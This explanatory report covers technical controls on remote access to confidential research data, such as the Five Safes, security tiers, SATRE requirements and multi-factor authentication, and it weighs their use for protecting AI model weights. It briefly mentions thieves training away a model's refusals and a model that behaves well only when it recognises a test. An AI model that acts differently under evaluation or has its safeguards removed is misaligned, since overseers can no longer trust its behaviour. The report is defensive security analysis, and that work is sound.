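# Technical controls on remote desktop access to confidential research data, and their use for AI model weights

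## How a remote session with confidential data works

A trusted research environment (TRE) is a controlled computing system in which approved researchers analyse confidential data without receiving a copy. Some operators call it a secure data environment or a data safe haven. Statistical offices, health services and universities run TREs. They mostly hold microdata, which are records about individual people, households or firms rather than published totals. The researcher usually opens a virtual desktop on the TRE's servers and operates it from her own screen and keyboard.

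*Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022), an interview study of 22 operators, gives a simple example. A researcher gets access to a table with the age, medication and hospital admissions of 5,000 people. She may calculate and publish how much less often patients over 60 on a particular drug go into hospital with heart problems, but the 5,000 rows never leave the research environment.

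### Why the service keeps the data

An alternative to a remote session is to remove the names from the data and send the researcher a file under contract. UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, let approved researchers download data to their own systems until late 2024, according to Financial Express' *Medical data of half a million British volunteers put up for sale*. In April 2026 the data appeared for sale on the Chinese website Alibaba. AP's *Health data of 500,000 members of a UK project offered for sale* (2026) reported that three research institutions in China had downloaded the data with permission. Ian Murray, the British technology minister, told Parliament that this was "a legitimate download by a legitimately accredited organisation" and not a leak.

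The listings came down before anyone bought the data, and UK Biobank revoked the institutions' access. Revoking access prevents further downloads but does not remove copies already made. The files contained no names or addresses, but Murray could not promise that nobody was identifiable, since the fields could include gender, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status and lifestyle habits. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, takes the case as evidence that review before access is not enough and that oversight has to continue for as long as researchers use the data. Continued oversight is hard when the data is on a computer that the data provider does not control.

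De-identified copies have other weaknesses, described in *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas, Atkins and colleagues, 2019), a design for secure environments at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science. A patient's name may survive in a free-text field or in the pixels of a medical scan. The recipient may combine the file with another dataset and identify people whom neither identifies alone. Because one institution removes the identifiers and another analyses the data, nobody can audit the whole process.

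*Confidentiality and linked data* (Ritchie and Smith, 2018) describes several ways statistical offices have tried to keep data on their own systems. A query server takes a request and returns a statistic. A remote job server runs the researcher's own code on the records and returns the output, so she never sees the records. The job server for the Luxembourg Income Study, a collection of household income data, had handled more than 10,000 requests without a breach of confidentiality. Its Australian counterpart suffered several deliberate, coordinated attacks, but the attackers wanted more control over the data and were not trying to identify anyone. Job servers make it awkward to clean and explore data, because researchers cannot look at the records.

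The remote research data centre removes that difficulty. The researcher can see and manipulate the records, but only through what Ritchie and Smith call a "window" onto the data, and every practical function stays on the data holder's machines. They say such centres began to spread worldwide as the standard method for sensitive microdata in 2003. According to Green and Ritchie's *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (2023), the board of the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) considered a proposal for a virtual data centre of this kind in early 2003.

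### The Five Safes

The ONS proposal came with a framework that split the management of confidential data into four dimensions. By 2008 the framework had gained a fifth, safe data, and in the early 2010s it took the name "Five Safes" at the suggestion of a researcher in New Zealand. Each dimension amounts to a question:

- Safe projects: is this a lawful, ethical and worthwhile use of the data?
- Safe people: can the service trust these users to follow its procedures?
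- Safe data: do the records contain more detail than the project needs?
- Safe settings: how well do the computers, the network and the room protect the data?
- Safe outputs: could the published results reveal something about an individual?

The remote desktop and the controls around it belong to safe settings, one of the Five Safes, which Green and Ritchie treat as scales that an operator adjusts together. For a file on the open internet, all the protection has to come from the data, so the publisher removes a great deal of detail. A secure facility also trains the users, isolates the environment and reviews every output, so it can leave nearly everything in the data and remove only direct identifiers such as names. However, a failure of the setting then exposes detailed records.

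The Five Safes framework does not specify how strong any control should be. Green and Ritchie call one UK government organisation's claim to be "Five Safes compliant" meaningless. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025) also reports considerable confusion about what the framework consists of. Someone judging a remote access service will learn more by following a session through it than from the framework.

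### The path of a session

The Standard Architecture for Trusted Research Environments (SATRE) is a useful guide to how these sessions work. Staff from several UK environments wrote the specification so that operators could check their own services against it. It marks each requirement as mandatory, recommended or optional. DARE UK's *SATRE 2.0 is here* announced a second version, which adds rules for environments that work together.

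The researcher with the 5,000 patient records needs only a web browser or a small remote desktop program on her laptop, because all the analysis happens elsewhere. A strict service accepts only a managed device, which an approved organisation configures and updates and on which she has no administrator rights.

The researcher's laptop connects from a network, such as a university's or her home broadband. The service can apply an IP allowlist, a list of network addresses from which it accepts connections. SATRE makes this control optional.

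Her connection reaches the gateway, a server that accepts connections from outside, checks logins and relays the virtual desktop. In the Turing Institute's design, the gateway machines are the only part of a sensitive environment open to outside connections. The control at this point is multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a hardware key. SATRE makes MFA mandatory for every user. After she logs in, the service issues a session token, a credential that lets the connection continue without a new login.

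Now the virtual desktop appears. The service sends her only images of it and receives only her keystrokes and mouse movements, a method called screen streaming or "pixel-only" access. When she opens the patient table, a server reads the file, draws the rows in a window and sends her a picture of that window, not the file. Remote desktop software can also carry virtual channels, which are separate streams within the same connection for data such as clipboard contents, files or print jobs. The service switches off the channels that could take data out and blocks the desktop's internet access. Most operators interviewed by Kavianpour and colleagues gave each user a separate virtual machine. A few let several users share one server, which uses the hardware more efficiently but isolates projects less.

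The desktop connects to a data store, which Arenas and colleagues divide into volumes with different permissions. One volume holds the source data and is read-only. A second is scratch space for cleaned and transformed data, and is emptied automatically at regular intervals. A third holds results that the researcher wants to publish. Permissions also limit each account to its own project's data.

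Her table of results leaves through the airlock, the only permitted route for files into or out of the environment. Staff check the file there before releasing it, and they commonly refuse a table if any figure in it describes fewer than five or ten people.

### Four threats

Each of these controls works against only some kinds of attacker. An outsider with stolen credentials logs in as a researcher, using her password or perhaps a live session token, and the gateway may not detect anything unusual. MFA, the allowlist and the managed device are largely meant to stop this person, who, once inside, can see whatever the researcher can see.

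A careless authorised user is a well-intentioned researcher who takes a short cut, such as copying a dataset to a personal device because the secure route is tiresome. Arenas and colleagues call this a "workaround breach". Modest obstacles help here, since this user is not trying very hard. But they also argue that needless restrictions produce "security fatigue" and make workarounds more likely, so a badly chosen control can add to the risk.

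Login controls do not stop a dishonest authorised user, who has passed the vetting, holds a valid hardware key and uses an approved laptop. Such a person can photograph the screen or run a program that captures it. SATRE acknowledges that operators cannot block every such route and calls for prevention "to a reasonable extent". Misuse that is not prevented has to be detected, which Ritchie and Smith consider straightforward, because remote data centres record activity and a search for particular individuals looks quite different from genuine research. But in interviews that Kavianpour and colleagues published four years later, some operators said that gaps in the audit trail left them unable to see what researchers had done. Many environments had little or no automated auditing.

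An attacker who controls the researcher's device or the gateway does not need to log in. Malicious software on her laptop can record what the session displays and type commands into a session she has already unlocked with her key. A compromised gateway is worse because every researcher's session passes through it.

It is hard to establish how often any of this happens. None of the operators Kavianpour and colleagues interviewed had suffered an incident they were obliged to report to a regulator. But only 22 of the 73 operators approached agreed to talk, and they could report only incidents they had noticed. Arenas and colleagues sort projects into five tiers of sensitivity. They treat hostile outsiders as a significant risk in the top two tiers, and infiltration of the research team as a significant risk only in the top tier. The UK Biobank listings don't fit this ordering well, because the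 data were de-identified research records of the kind that thousands of scientists use, and the misuse began with accredited institutions.

### Model weights and the people who need them

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. TREs already handle weights as a form of output. When a researcher trains a model on patient records and asks to take it out of the TRE, the airlock staff have to check a file of numbers that they cannot interpret. Nine of the 22 operators told Kavianpour and colleagues that algorithms and software are very challenging to check, since a malicious user could hide individual records in them.

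For an AI developer, the confidential data is the model's weights. Training a large model is expensive, and a competitor who obtains the weights gets the model without paying to train it. A thief can also run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it to help with tasks it would otherwise refuse, such as a cyberattack.

Many outside researchers don't need the weights file. They send prompts through a query interface and receive the model's answers while the weights stay with the developer, much as a query server returns a table. This is enough to measure how often a model answers medical questions correctly or refuses dangerous requests.

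Interpretability researchers usually need more access than an interface that returns only text can provide. They try to explain how a model arrives at an answer by studying the numbers it computes between the prompt and the reply. To do this, they have to record those numbers, change some of them and run the model again to see what happens.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights. Some developers sell it as a hosted service, but customers can use only the methods and settings the developer offers, so someone who wants to try a new training method needs to run her own code on the weights. Some safety tests also require this kind of access. To find out whether a thief could remove a model's refusals, a tester has to try to train them away. A tester who suspects that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test may want to examine its internal state as well as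 its answers.

These researchers need to run their own code on machines that hold the weights, but they do not need to keep a copy. The researcher with the 5,000 patient records is in roughly the same position, and a remote desktop could in principle serve both.

Confidential records and model weights differ in how much must leak to do damage. One operator told Kavianpour and colleagues about a dataset in which a field that normally contained hospital names contained private addresses in some records. The operator withdrew the data and supplied a corrected version, and nothing left the environment, but researchers had already seen the addresses on their screens. One such row, which a user can photograph or remember, may be enough to harm the person it describes. A screenful of weights is useless to a thief, who needs nearly the whole file, or a compressed version of it, to run the model.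 For a large model, that can mean hundreds of gigabytes or more. A phone camera is therefore a serious problem for a health data service but a minor one for the owner of the weights, who has more to fear from a channel that can carry out large amounts of data, even slowly over weeks, before anyone notices.

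## Choosing controls to match the sensitivity of the data

An operator must decide how strict each control on the path of a session should be for a particular project. The Alan Turing Institute's *Sensitivity tiers* assumes that more security means less usability. The Institute therefore sorts projects into five tiers and tightens the controls from one tier to the next, so that only sensitive projects bear the full burden. It built the tiers into its Data Safe Haven, software that creates a separate secure environment for each project. Arenas and colleagues explained the reasoning in their 2019 design paper.

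### How a project gets its tier

Arenas and colleagues classify a "work package", which consists of the data, the planned analysis, the tools and the results the team expects. They do not give the dataset itself a permanent tier, because an analysis can produce something more sensitive than its sources. For example, a team might study public social media posts and end up with a list of people who seem to have an undiagnosed neurological condition, which needs much stronger protection than the posts.

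The five tiers cover the following kinds of work:

- Tier 0: public information, where the results are also safe to publish.
- Tier 1: data that the team could publish without embarrassment but keeps private for now, to stay ahead of competitors.
- Tier 2: pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, if the people classifying it are strongly confident that nobody could re-identify anyone. This tier also takes commercial information whose disclosure would do little harm.
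- Tier 3: personal data, pseudonymised data that inspires only weak confidence, and information that is commercially, legally or politically sensitive.
- Tier 4: data whose disclosure would seriously threaten someone's safety, and data that organised criminals or states are likely to attack.

The weights of a leading AI model would probably belong in Tier 4 under these definitions, because a state might well try to steal them.

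Up to three people choose the tier: the investigator who leads the research project, a representative of the organisation that provided the data, and a referee with no stake in the project. Arenas and colleagues call for a referee whenever the work is likely to reach Tier 2 or above. Each person works through the same flowchart alone, and then they compare answers. The data usually goes into a Tier 3 environment first so that the investigator can look at it before deciding, but nobody may start the analysis until everyone agrees on the tier. If they cannot agree and the project goes ahead anyway, the highest tier anyone proposed applies. If anyone suspects the data belongs in Tier 4, the group reconsiders the whole project before moving any data.

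If the table of 5,000 patients has codes in place of names, the project's tier depends on how confident the people classifying it are that nobody could work out who the patients are. Strong confidence would put the project in Tier 2, and weak confidence would put it in Tier 3. If they are absolutely confident, the data counts as anonymous and the project can go in Tier 1, although Arenas and colleagues warn that truly anonymous data is rarer than many people think. If the researcher later wants to link the table to another dataset, everyone has to classify the project again.

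The referee is there because the data provider and the researcher each have one-sided incentives. The provider barely notices when strict controls slow a project down, and can blame the delay on the research team. The researcher feels the delay every day but bears less of the risk if the tier is too low. Referees are unpaid, however, and Arenas and colleagues concede that an institution will need time to recruit enough of them. They suggest that research programme managers fill in until then.

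### The controls at each tier

The Alan Turing Institute's *Built-in technical controls* gives the default controls for Tiers 0 to 3 and the Institute's rules on rooms and approvals. The table below combines these with the Institute's rules on internet access and software. The Tier 4 column contains only what Arenas and colleagues proposed in 2019, because the Institute supplies no default controls for that tier.

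| | Tiers 0 and 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 (2019 proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Any | Approved institutional networks | Restricted networks that only known researchers can use | Restricted network |
| Device | Researcher's own | Researcher's own | Managed device | Managed device |
| Room | Anywhere | Anywhere | Space with controlled entry, where outsiders cannot see the screen | Secure room for project members only, without phones |
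| Copy and paste to or from the researcher's device | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Internet access from inside | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Software packages | Any | Everything in the standard Python and R collections | Approved packages only | Approved packages only |
| Who approves a new user | Investigator | Investigator | Investigator and referee | Project manager and data provider |
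| Who approves data going in or out | Investigator and data provider | Investigator, data provider and referee | Investigator, data provider and referee | Investigator, data provider and referee |
| Who approves new code | Investigator | Investigator | Investigator and referee | Investigator and referee |

Arenas and colleagues match the controls at each tier to the attackers they expect there. At Tier 2 they worry mainly about well-meaning researchers who take short cuts, and about data that everyone wrongly believes to be anonymous. Blocking the clipboard and the internet connection makes short cuts harder, and a referee may notice that the data isn't anonymous. These measures don't require control over the researcher's laptop or the room she works in.

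Break-ins become a serious concern at Tier 3. The attackers Arenas and colleagues consider include activists, investigative journalists, competent lone hackers and most criminals, but not states or the most capable criminal gangs. The Institute responds by restricting the network, the device and the room, since an outsider could reach a session through any of them. Arenas and colleagues consider the step from Tier 2 to Tier 3 the most important in the scheme, both for the institution's risk and for researchers' productivity.

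Tier 4 adds the possibility that an attacker has joined the research team. The proposal is to lock the computers to the desks and keep phones out of the room to stop researchers from removing data. The Alan Turing Institute had not worked with any Tier 4 project when it wrote *Sensitivity tiers*, and it had done "only some limited thinking" about suitable controls, beyond expecting tighter limits on rooms. An AI developer who adopted the scheme for valuable weights would therefore have no tested configuration to copy.

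Services with the same tier number can also have different controls. In the Data Safe Haven software, the only technical control that Tier 3 adds to Tier 2 is a shorter list of approved packages. The managed devices, secure rooms and restricted networks are the Turing Institute's own arrangements, so another organisation could install the software, select Tier 3 and have none of them. Its system manager can also relax most of the defaults. Someone judging a "Tier 3" service needs to check each row of the table separately.

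The rules have also changed since 2019. Arenas and colleagues wanted Tier 3 work to happen in research offices, and would have refused access to managed laptops outside the building. The Alan Turing Institute now accepts a researcher's home as secure enough if she takes care that family members cannot see the screen. The controls on copying at Tier 2, however, have become stricter. The 2019 paper recommended forbidding researchers to copy data out but not blocking it technically, although it also described a working version that did block it. The current software blocks it, with the minor drawback that a password manager can no longer fill in the researcher's login details.

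### The cost of unnecessary controls

Arenas and colleagues argue that putting every project in the highest available tier makes data less safe, because it encourages researchers to breach policy by working around the controls. Some researchers will also decline to join a project with cumbersome rules, and the institution loses their expertise. Arenas and colleagues hold an institution morally responsible for a breach even when researchers broke its policy by avoiding the secure service. On this view, making the service pleasant to use helps protect the data.

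For this reason, the Institute generally keeps Tier 0 and Tier 1 projects out of the Data Safe Haven and helps those researchers use ordinary devices and cloud services sensibly. Arenas and colleagues also advise against issuing a managed laptop that only connects to the secure environment, because they expect this to waste money and time. They prefer to issue a managed laptop with a full set of research software, which the researcher can also use for her other work.

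Even a modest control can do harm if an operator takes it too far. At Tier 2, researchers install software packages from a copy of the public collections kept inside the environment. Arenas and colleagues allow that copy to lag behind the public version by up to six weeks, because a short delay gives people time to notice a malicious update. A longer delay would also hold back security fixes, so they want critical fixes added without the delay.

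The argument about workarounds is plausible, but Arenas and colleagues do not measure how often strict controls cause them, so an operator cannot use the paper to calculate how much strictness is too much. They also warn that putting data in too low a tier can lead to fines and legal action, and that a scandal at one institution may lead the public to withdraw permission for researchers everywhere to use such data. They argue for classifying data accurately. An operator can apply this argument by checking whether each proposed control would stop an attacker who is likely at that tier, a test that a locked room for Tier 1 data fails.

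### What SATRE requires

The Turing tiers are one institution's way of matching controls to the sensitivity of data. SATRE sets a common minimum and leaves any further controls to each operator. *SATRE Standardised Architecture for Trusted Research Environments* reports that version 1.0 had 160 statements and that a service had to meet the 75 mandatory ones to comply.

Version 1.0 of SATRE appeared in October 2023 and version 2.0 in June 2026, according to the project's website. Two small releases in 2025 fixed diagrams and typographical errors and added a comparison with other standards (SATRE, *Changes*, 2025). Version 2.0 did not change the controls that matter most for remote access. Its requirements for the clipboard, internet access, security updates, penetration tests, login and network limits are the same as in SATRE's *Computing technology and Information Security* and *Data management*,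 which preserve the earlier text. The new rules for TREs that work together require them, for example, to agree on minimum standards for encryption, so that the weakest member does not undermine the others.

These are the most relevant requirements in version 2.0:

| Mandatory | Recommended | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Stop users copying data out through the clipboard | Carry out penetration tests, in which testers try to break in | Limit access to particular networks or places |
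| Block outbound internet connections by default | Scan for known weaknesses | Protect the rooms where researchers work |
| Have a process for applying security updates to all infrastructure software | Apply those updates automatically | Restrict which software packages researchers can install |
| Require MFA for every user | Record who opened which dataset, and when | Offer predefined security tiers |
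| Encrypt stored data, and data travelling to or from the TRE | Encrypt data travelling inside the TRE | Model likely threats |

Some of the mandatory rules leave room for choice. An operator must stop data leaving through the clipboard but may let the researcher paste text in, which is convenient if she wrote her code elsewhere. An operator may also open limited internet connections for particular services. For instance, commercial analysis software sometimes has to contact a licence server when it starts, and the operator must then make sure only licensing information goes out.

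The requirement for security updates specifically includes remote desktop portals, but it can be met with just a process for applying updates. SATRE recommends automatic updates rather than requiring them, partly because a system cut off from the internet is harder to update.

The minimum controls are weakest on detection. Operators must record general usage, such as the number of users and projects, but logging who opened which dataset is only recommended. Without that log, an operator may have little chance of catching a dishonest authorised user. Penetration tests also deserve more weight, because an operator who never commissions one may not discover a security flaw in the gateway until an attacker exploits it.

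No statement in SATRE requires a managed device either. A service could meet every mandatory requirement and still let a researcher connect from her own laptop in a café. These mandatory requirements are close to the Turing Institute's Tier 2 without the IP allowlist. The defaults for Tiers 0 and 1 would not meet them, because they permit copy and paste and outbound internet access.

SATRE requires an operator to explain which kinds of data its environment can hold, in terms that data owners and researchers understand. It also encourages operators to evaluate themselves against the whole specification, and some have published the results. Anyone assessing a service can ask for this evaluation, but should remember that it is a self-assessment and look closely at the recommended and optional statements.

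### How national services set the same controls

National data services make the same decisions for a much wider group of users. The UK Data Service runs SecureLab, which gives researchers remote access to detailed social and economic data from several owners. The ONS runs the Secure Research Service for its own data and other government data. The following table compares their rules with the Turing Institute's Tier 3, based on the UK Data Service's *SecureLab working from home* and the ONS's *Accessing the Secure Research Service*.

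| | Turing Institute, Tier 3 | SecureLab | ONS Secure Research Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Depends on which networks the Institute approves | UK only | UK only |
| Connection from home | Through a restricted network | Through the institution's VPN or the researcher's office computer | Through the organisation's VPN |
| Device | Managed by the Institute or a partner | Owned and managed by the researcher's institution | Approved device from the researcher's organisation |
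| Place of work | Controlled space, which may be a home | Office, or home with permission for that project | Office or recorded home address, depending on the project and the organisation |
| Screen and phone | Outsiders must not see the screen | Researcher locks the screen | No phones, except to receive login codes |
| Who allows the access | Investigator and referee | UK Data Service, which screens a form | ONS, under an agreement with the organisation |

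(A VPN, or virtual private network, is an encrypted connection that makes a computer at home part of the institution's network.)

All three require a device that the researcher does not administer, which puts SecureLab and the ONS service nearer to Tier 3 than to Tier 2. This makes sense because the national services hold detailed records that would often count as personal data, or as data whose pseudonymisation inspires only weak confidence.

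Differences in the data also explain why the two national services have rules that work much like tiers, rather than one rule for everybody. The UK Data Service (2025) may check a researcher's computer and network before she works from home, depending on the dataset. Permission for one project does not extend to another. At the ONS, the permitted route depends on the access level of both the project and the researcher's organisation, so a researcher may have to go into the office for one project but be able to work on another from home.

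The ONS relies more heavily on employers because it is a national service and cannot build a restricted network for every university in the country, as the Turing Institute can for its own staff and a few partners. It instead makes an agreement with each organisation, known as assured organisational connectivity, and then accepts connections from that organisation's offices or its researchers' homes. *Data access across the UK*, from ADR UK, a partnership that opens government records to researchers, reported 20 more such agreements in a single year. This approach lets the service reach many more researchers, but its security depends partly on how well each employer looks after its laptops. France's secure data access centre avoids that dependence by supplying its own terminal, the SD-Box.

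Law and contracts can require a control regardless of how sensitive the data seems. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Determine security tier*, a project team there chooses its tier based on a data protection assessment and any agreements with the data's owners. A cautious owner can therefore demand stricter controls than the flowchart alone would give. A licence agreement binds researchers to SecureLab's rules, and they breach it if they connect from abroad or if they work at home without submitting the form.

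UK LLC, which links health and other records to data from long-running population studies, also bans foreign access. One likely reason is that a British service can more easily investigate and penalise a researcher whose employer is in the same country.

Several of these rules depend on trusting the researcher. A connection through a university's VPN reaches the service from the university's IP address, so the service may not be able to tell whether the researcher is at her recorded home address or in a hotel. The ONS's ban on phones is stricter than anything in the Turing Institute's Tier 3, and resembles the rule that Arenas and colleagues proposed for the locked room in Tier 4. Staff can enforce that rule by collecting phones at the door of the locked room, but the ONS has to rely on a researcher at home to put her phone away.

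## Checking who is logging in

The rules on rooms, phones and countries apply to particular people, so a service has to check that the person connecting is one of them. It does this mainly at login.

### The steps of a login

The researcher with the 5,000 patient records cannot log in to the Alan Turing Institute's Data Safe Haven with her university account. A system manager, one of the people who run the Haven, creates a separate account for her, so someone who steals her email password can't use it to open her research session unless she chose the same password for both.

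The system manager also adds her account to a security group, the list of accounts that may enter her project's environment. Taking her off the list ends her access to the project.

To start work, the researcher enters her username and password at the gateway, which then requires a second factor. In the Data Safe Haven, this is a phone call or a notification in a phone app.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes detailed rules for these steps in SP 800-63-4. The volume on logins is *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025). NIST writes mainly for US federal agencies, but other operators can check their logins against the rules.

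According to NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a password needs at least eight characters if the user also has a second factor, and at least 15 if the password is the only factor. The service must reject common or stolen passwords but must not force users to change their passwords at regular intervals. It must also disable a login method after at most 100 consecutive wrong attempts. At that limit, an attacker guessing a six-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

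If both factors are correct, the service issues a session token, a random value that the researcher's browser usually keeps in a cookie and sends back with each request. An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it, so a thief who copies it needs neither the password nor the second factor. NIST's *Session Management* describes an emerging technique that ties the token to a secret on the researcher's device. Her browser must prove it still has the secret, so a copied token should not work on another computer.

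### What each second factor proves

A second factor should stop an attacker who has only the password. Second-factor methods differ in what they prove and how an attacker can bypass them.

| Second factor | What it proves | Stops an attacker who has only the password? | Stops a fake page that relays the login? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text message or phone call | Control of a phone number | Yes, unless the attacker takes over the number | No |
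| App notification with an "approve" button | Someone with the phone tapped the button | Not if she approves a request she did not make | No |
| App notification plus a number to copy | Someone with the phone could also see the login page's number | Yes, unless the attacker persuades her to copy a number | No |
| One-time code from an app or a small device | Possession of the device that makes the codes | Yes, unless she passes on a code | No |
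| Passkey that copies itself between devices | Control of one of those devices or of the account that links them | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware key | Possession of that particular key | Yes | Yes |

An attacker who persuades the phone company to move a researcher's number to a new SIM card will receive the login codes sent to her by text message or call. The phone network is the only method that NIST classes as "restricted". An organisation that uses it must accept the risk, offer an alternative and plan for a time when the method is no longer acceptable.

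An attacker who has the password can also keep sending the researcher notifications until she approves one to make them stop. NIST calls this an "authentication fatigue" attack and no longer accepts approval alone. The researcher must now also copy a number from one screen to the other, for example by typing the number on the login page into the app. Picking the number from a short list is not enough, because she might guess correctly. NIST gives no figures for how often these attacks succeed.

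An app or device calculates a one-time code from a secret it stores, usually combined with the current time. The server holds the same secret, repeats the calculation and compares the results. Each code works once and soon expires. However, an attacker who steals the secrets from the server can generate every user's codes.

A hardware key is a small device that plugs into the laptop or connects to it wirelessly. It signs each login with a private key that never leaves the device. The server stores only the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one. A passkey uses the same method but is usually stored on a phone or laptop. Many passkeys sync to the owner's other devices through a cloud account. This helps if the owner loses her phone, but someone who takes over the cloud account may get the passkey too.

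### Why a fake page can use a code but not a key

Phishing means tricking people into giving their login details to an impostor. Suppose the researcher follows a link in an email to a page that looks like the gateway's login page but is run by an attacker. The attacker's server has opened the real login page, and when she types her password, the server enters it there. The gateway then asks for a code, so the fake page asks her for it and the server passes that on too. The gateway issues a session token to the attacker. Her code was genuine and had not expired, but nothing tied it to a direct connection between her and the gateway.

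A hardware key or passkey prevents this in the following way:

1. When she registers the key, it creates a secret for the gateway's web address.
2. At each login, the gateway sends a random number for the key to sign.
3. The browser tells the key which address it is connected to, and the key uses only the secret for that address.
4. A fake page has a different address, even if only one letter has changed. The key has no secret for it, so the attacker gets no signature to pass on.

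NIST calls this "verifier name binding". WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys and most hardware keys, works this way. The protection does not rely on the researcher noticing a wrong address.

US government identity cards use a stronger method, channel binding. The card signs the login together with values unique to that encrypted connection, so an attacker cannot use the signature on his own connection to the service. Channel binding works even if the attacker has obtained a false certificate for the service's real address.

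Relay attacks are common and need little skill. Tycoon 2FA, which appeared in August 2023, sold criminals ready-made tools for these attacks. iTnews' *Europol and tech firms take down Tycoon 2FA bypass service* describes how it relayed real Microsoft and Google login pages. According to Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026), its customers sent tens of millions of messages that reached more than 500,000 organisations a month.

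By mid-2025 Tycoon 2FA accounted for 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked, according to ThaiCERT's *Europol and Microsoft Dismantle Tycoon 2FA Phishing Infrastructure* (2026). Datta's *Microsoft leads global coalition in coordinated attack against Tycoon 2FA* gives an estimate of 96,000 victims, more than 55,000 of them Microsoft customers. Police and technology companies seized 330 of the service's web domains in March 2026, but CrowdStrike, which sells security software, reports in *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* that the service survived.

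These numbers mostly concern email accounts and do not measure how often criminals attack research gateways. An attacker has to build a relay for a gateway that has its own accounts and login page, so it is a less convenient target than a service that accepts the researcher's ordinary Microsoft login.

Attackers can also get in without a stolen login, by exploiting software flaws. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), from the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of data breaches, reports that attackers got in this way in 31% of cases. Flaws had never before overtaken stolen credentials. Better second factors do not help if the gateway's software has such a flaw.

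### The NIST levels

NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* defines three grades of login:

- AAL1 accepts a password alone.
- AAL2 requires two factors. The service must offer at least one phishing-resistant method, but its users may choose another. US federal agencies must use at least this level when they put personal information online, and must make their own staff, contractors and partners use a phishing-resistant method.
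- AAL3 requires a phishing-resistant key that nobody can copy off its hardware, which rules out passkeys that copy themselves between devices. The user also needs a password, PIN or biometric, and has to take an action such as pressing a button. The action makes it harder for malicious software on her laptop to use the key without her knowledge.

The Data Safe Haven login described by the Turing Institute does not meet AAL2, because neither a phone call nor an app notification is phishing-resistant. The ONS, which lets researchers use their phones at home only to receive login codes, probably has the same weakness. Hardware keys would fix this and also let the ONS ban phones completely. Neither organisation has to follow NIST's guidelines, and both restrict the networks that researchers connect from, which may stop a relay server. AAL3 is still a sensible target for Tier 3 data and anything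 more sensitive.

The service has to buy hardware keys, and each researcher needs a spare or some other way to recover her account. Recovery can undo the security benefit of the keys if a helpdesk will register a new one for anyone who sends a convincing email. A weaker fallback method is also dangerous, because an attacker can use a fake page to tell the researcher that her key has failed and ask for a code instead.

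### When a researcher lends her account

MFA protects an account only if its holder wants to keep other people out. A researcher who wants to lend her account can tell a colleague her password and read out a code, approve a notification from home, or hand over her hardware key with its PIN. The login then succeeds at any NIST level.

When someone lends their account, the borrower may have had no vetting or training. The service's records show the lender's name, so any investigation starts with the wrong person. In two of the three offers of UK Biobank data for sale in April 2026, someone not registered on the project had used a registered researcher's account, according to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026). The report relied on explanations from the institutions that it could not verify.

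People sometimes lend their accounts without malicious intent. A supervisor may share an account with a new student who is still waiting for approval, because it seems like a harmless shortcut. Approving new users faster removes this motive without weakening any control.

A service can also make each user personally responsible. The Leibniz Institute for Educational Trajectories (LIfBi) runs RemoteNEPS, a remote service for data from Germany's National Educational Panel Study. Every project member who plans to use it must sign a supplementary contract, LIfBi's *RemoteNEPS-Ergänzungsvertrag* (2018). Signing may deter users from lending their logins, and it makes penalties easier to impose, but it does not help the service detect that someone else is at the keyboard.

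### Fingerprints and faces

A fingerprint is harder to share than a password, but NIST allows biometrics in a login only alongside a physical device such as a phone or hardware key. The system must not wrongly accept a stranger more than once in 10,000 attempts, and it should reject the right person less than 5% of the time. NIST does not allow voice recognition.

Whether a fingerprint check stops a researcher from lending her login depends on where the fingerprint is compared with the stored copy. NIST prefers the user's own device, because an attack on a central system could affect many people at once. But the device then sends the service only confirmation that a fingerprint matched. If the researcher has added a colleague's fingerprint to her phone, the colleague can pass the check too.

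A service could instead issue locked devices and record each fingerprint in person, which is expensive for a national service with users in many cities. It could also compare fingerprints centrally, but it would then have to protect the stored biometric data. NIST always requires a non-biometric alternative, since some people cannot or will not use a fingerprint reader. A researcher who wants to lend her account can choose that alternative, unless the service makes it as hard to share as a fingerprint.

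### Typing patterns

Software can also try to recognise a person from the way she types. *Keystroke Dynamics* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that this needs only an ordinary keyboard and works remotely. The user first types some samples, and the software builds a template from the timing of her keystrokes. At a later login, it scores a new sample against the template.

RemoteNEPS checks a researcher's identity by how she types. She types her username and a sample sentence, and the software compares her typing with a profile based on her last ten successful logins, according to LIfBi's *Biometric authentication of Data Users by Keystroke Biometrics* (2019). She can record her first profile through a website, according to LIfBi's *Research data center facilitates access to sensitive NEPS data*.

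A person's typing may change over time, as Biometric Update's *New benchmark proposed for keystroke dynamics verification* points out, and the rolling profile adjusts for this. But if the software wrongly accepts someone using a borrowed login, that person's typing becomes part of the profile and may make another wrong acceptance more likely. If the first sample is recorded online, a colleague could type it instead of the account holder.

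LIfBi likens the uniqueness of a person's typing to that of their handwriting, but its notice to users gives no error rates. Readers therefore can't tell how many people using someone else's login the check would stop, or how often it locks out the right person. NIST counts typing patterns as biometrics, so its rules would require a physical device in addition to a username and a typed sentence.

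The check also reduces researchers' privacy. Bauspieß et al., who study typing rhythm as an addition to passwords, note that EU data protection law treats biometric characteristics as sensitive. LIfBi keeps the typing data until the end of the tenth year after the researcher's contract finishes.

A user determined to lend her account can defeat any check that happens only at login, because she can type the sentence herself and then give her colleague the keyboard. Checking the typing throughout the session would address this, but remote desktops make it difficult.

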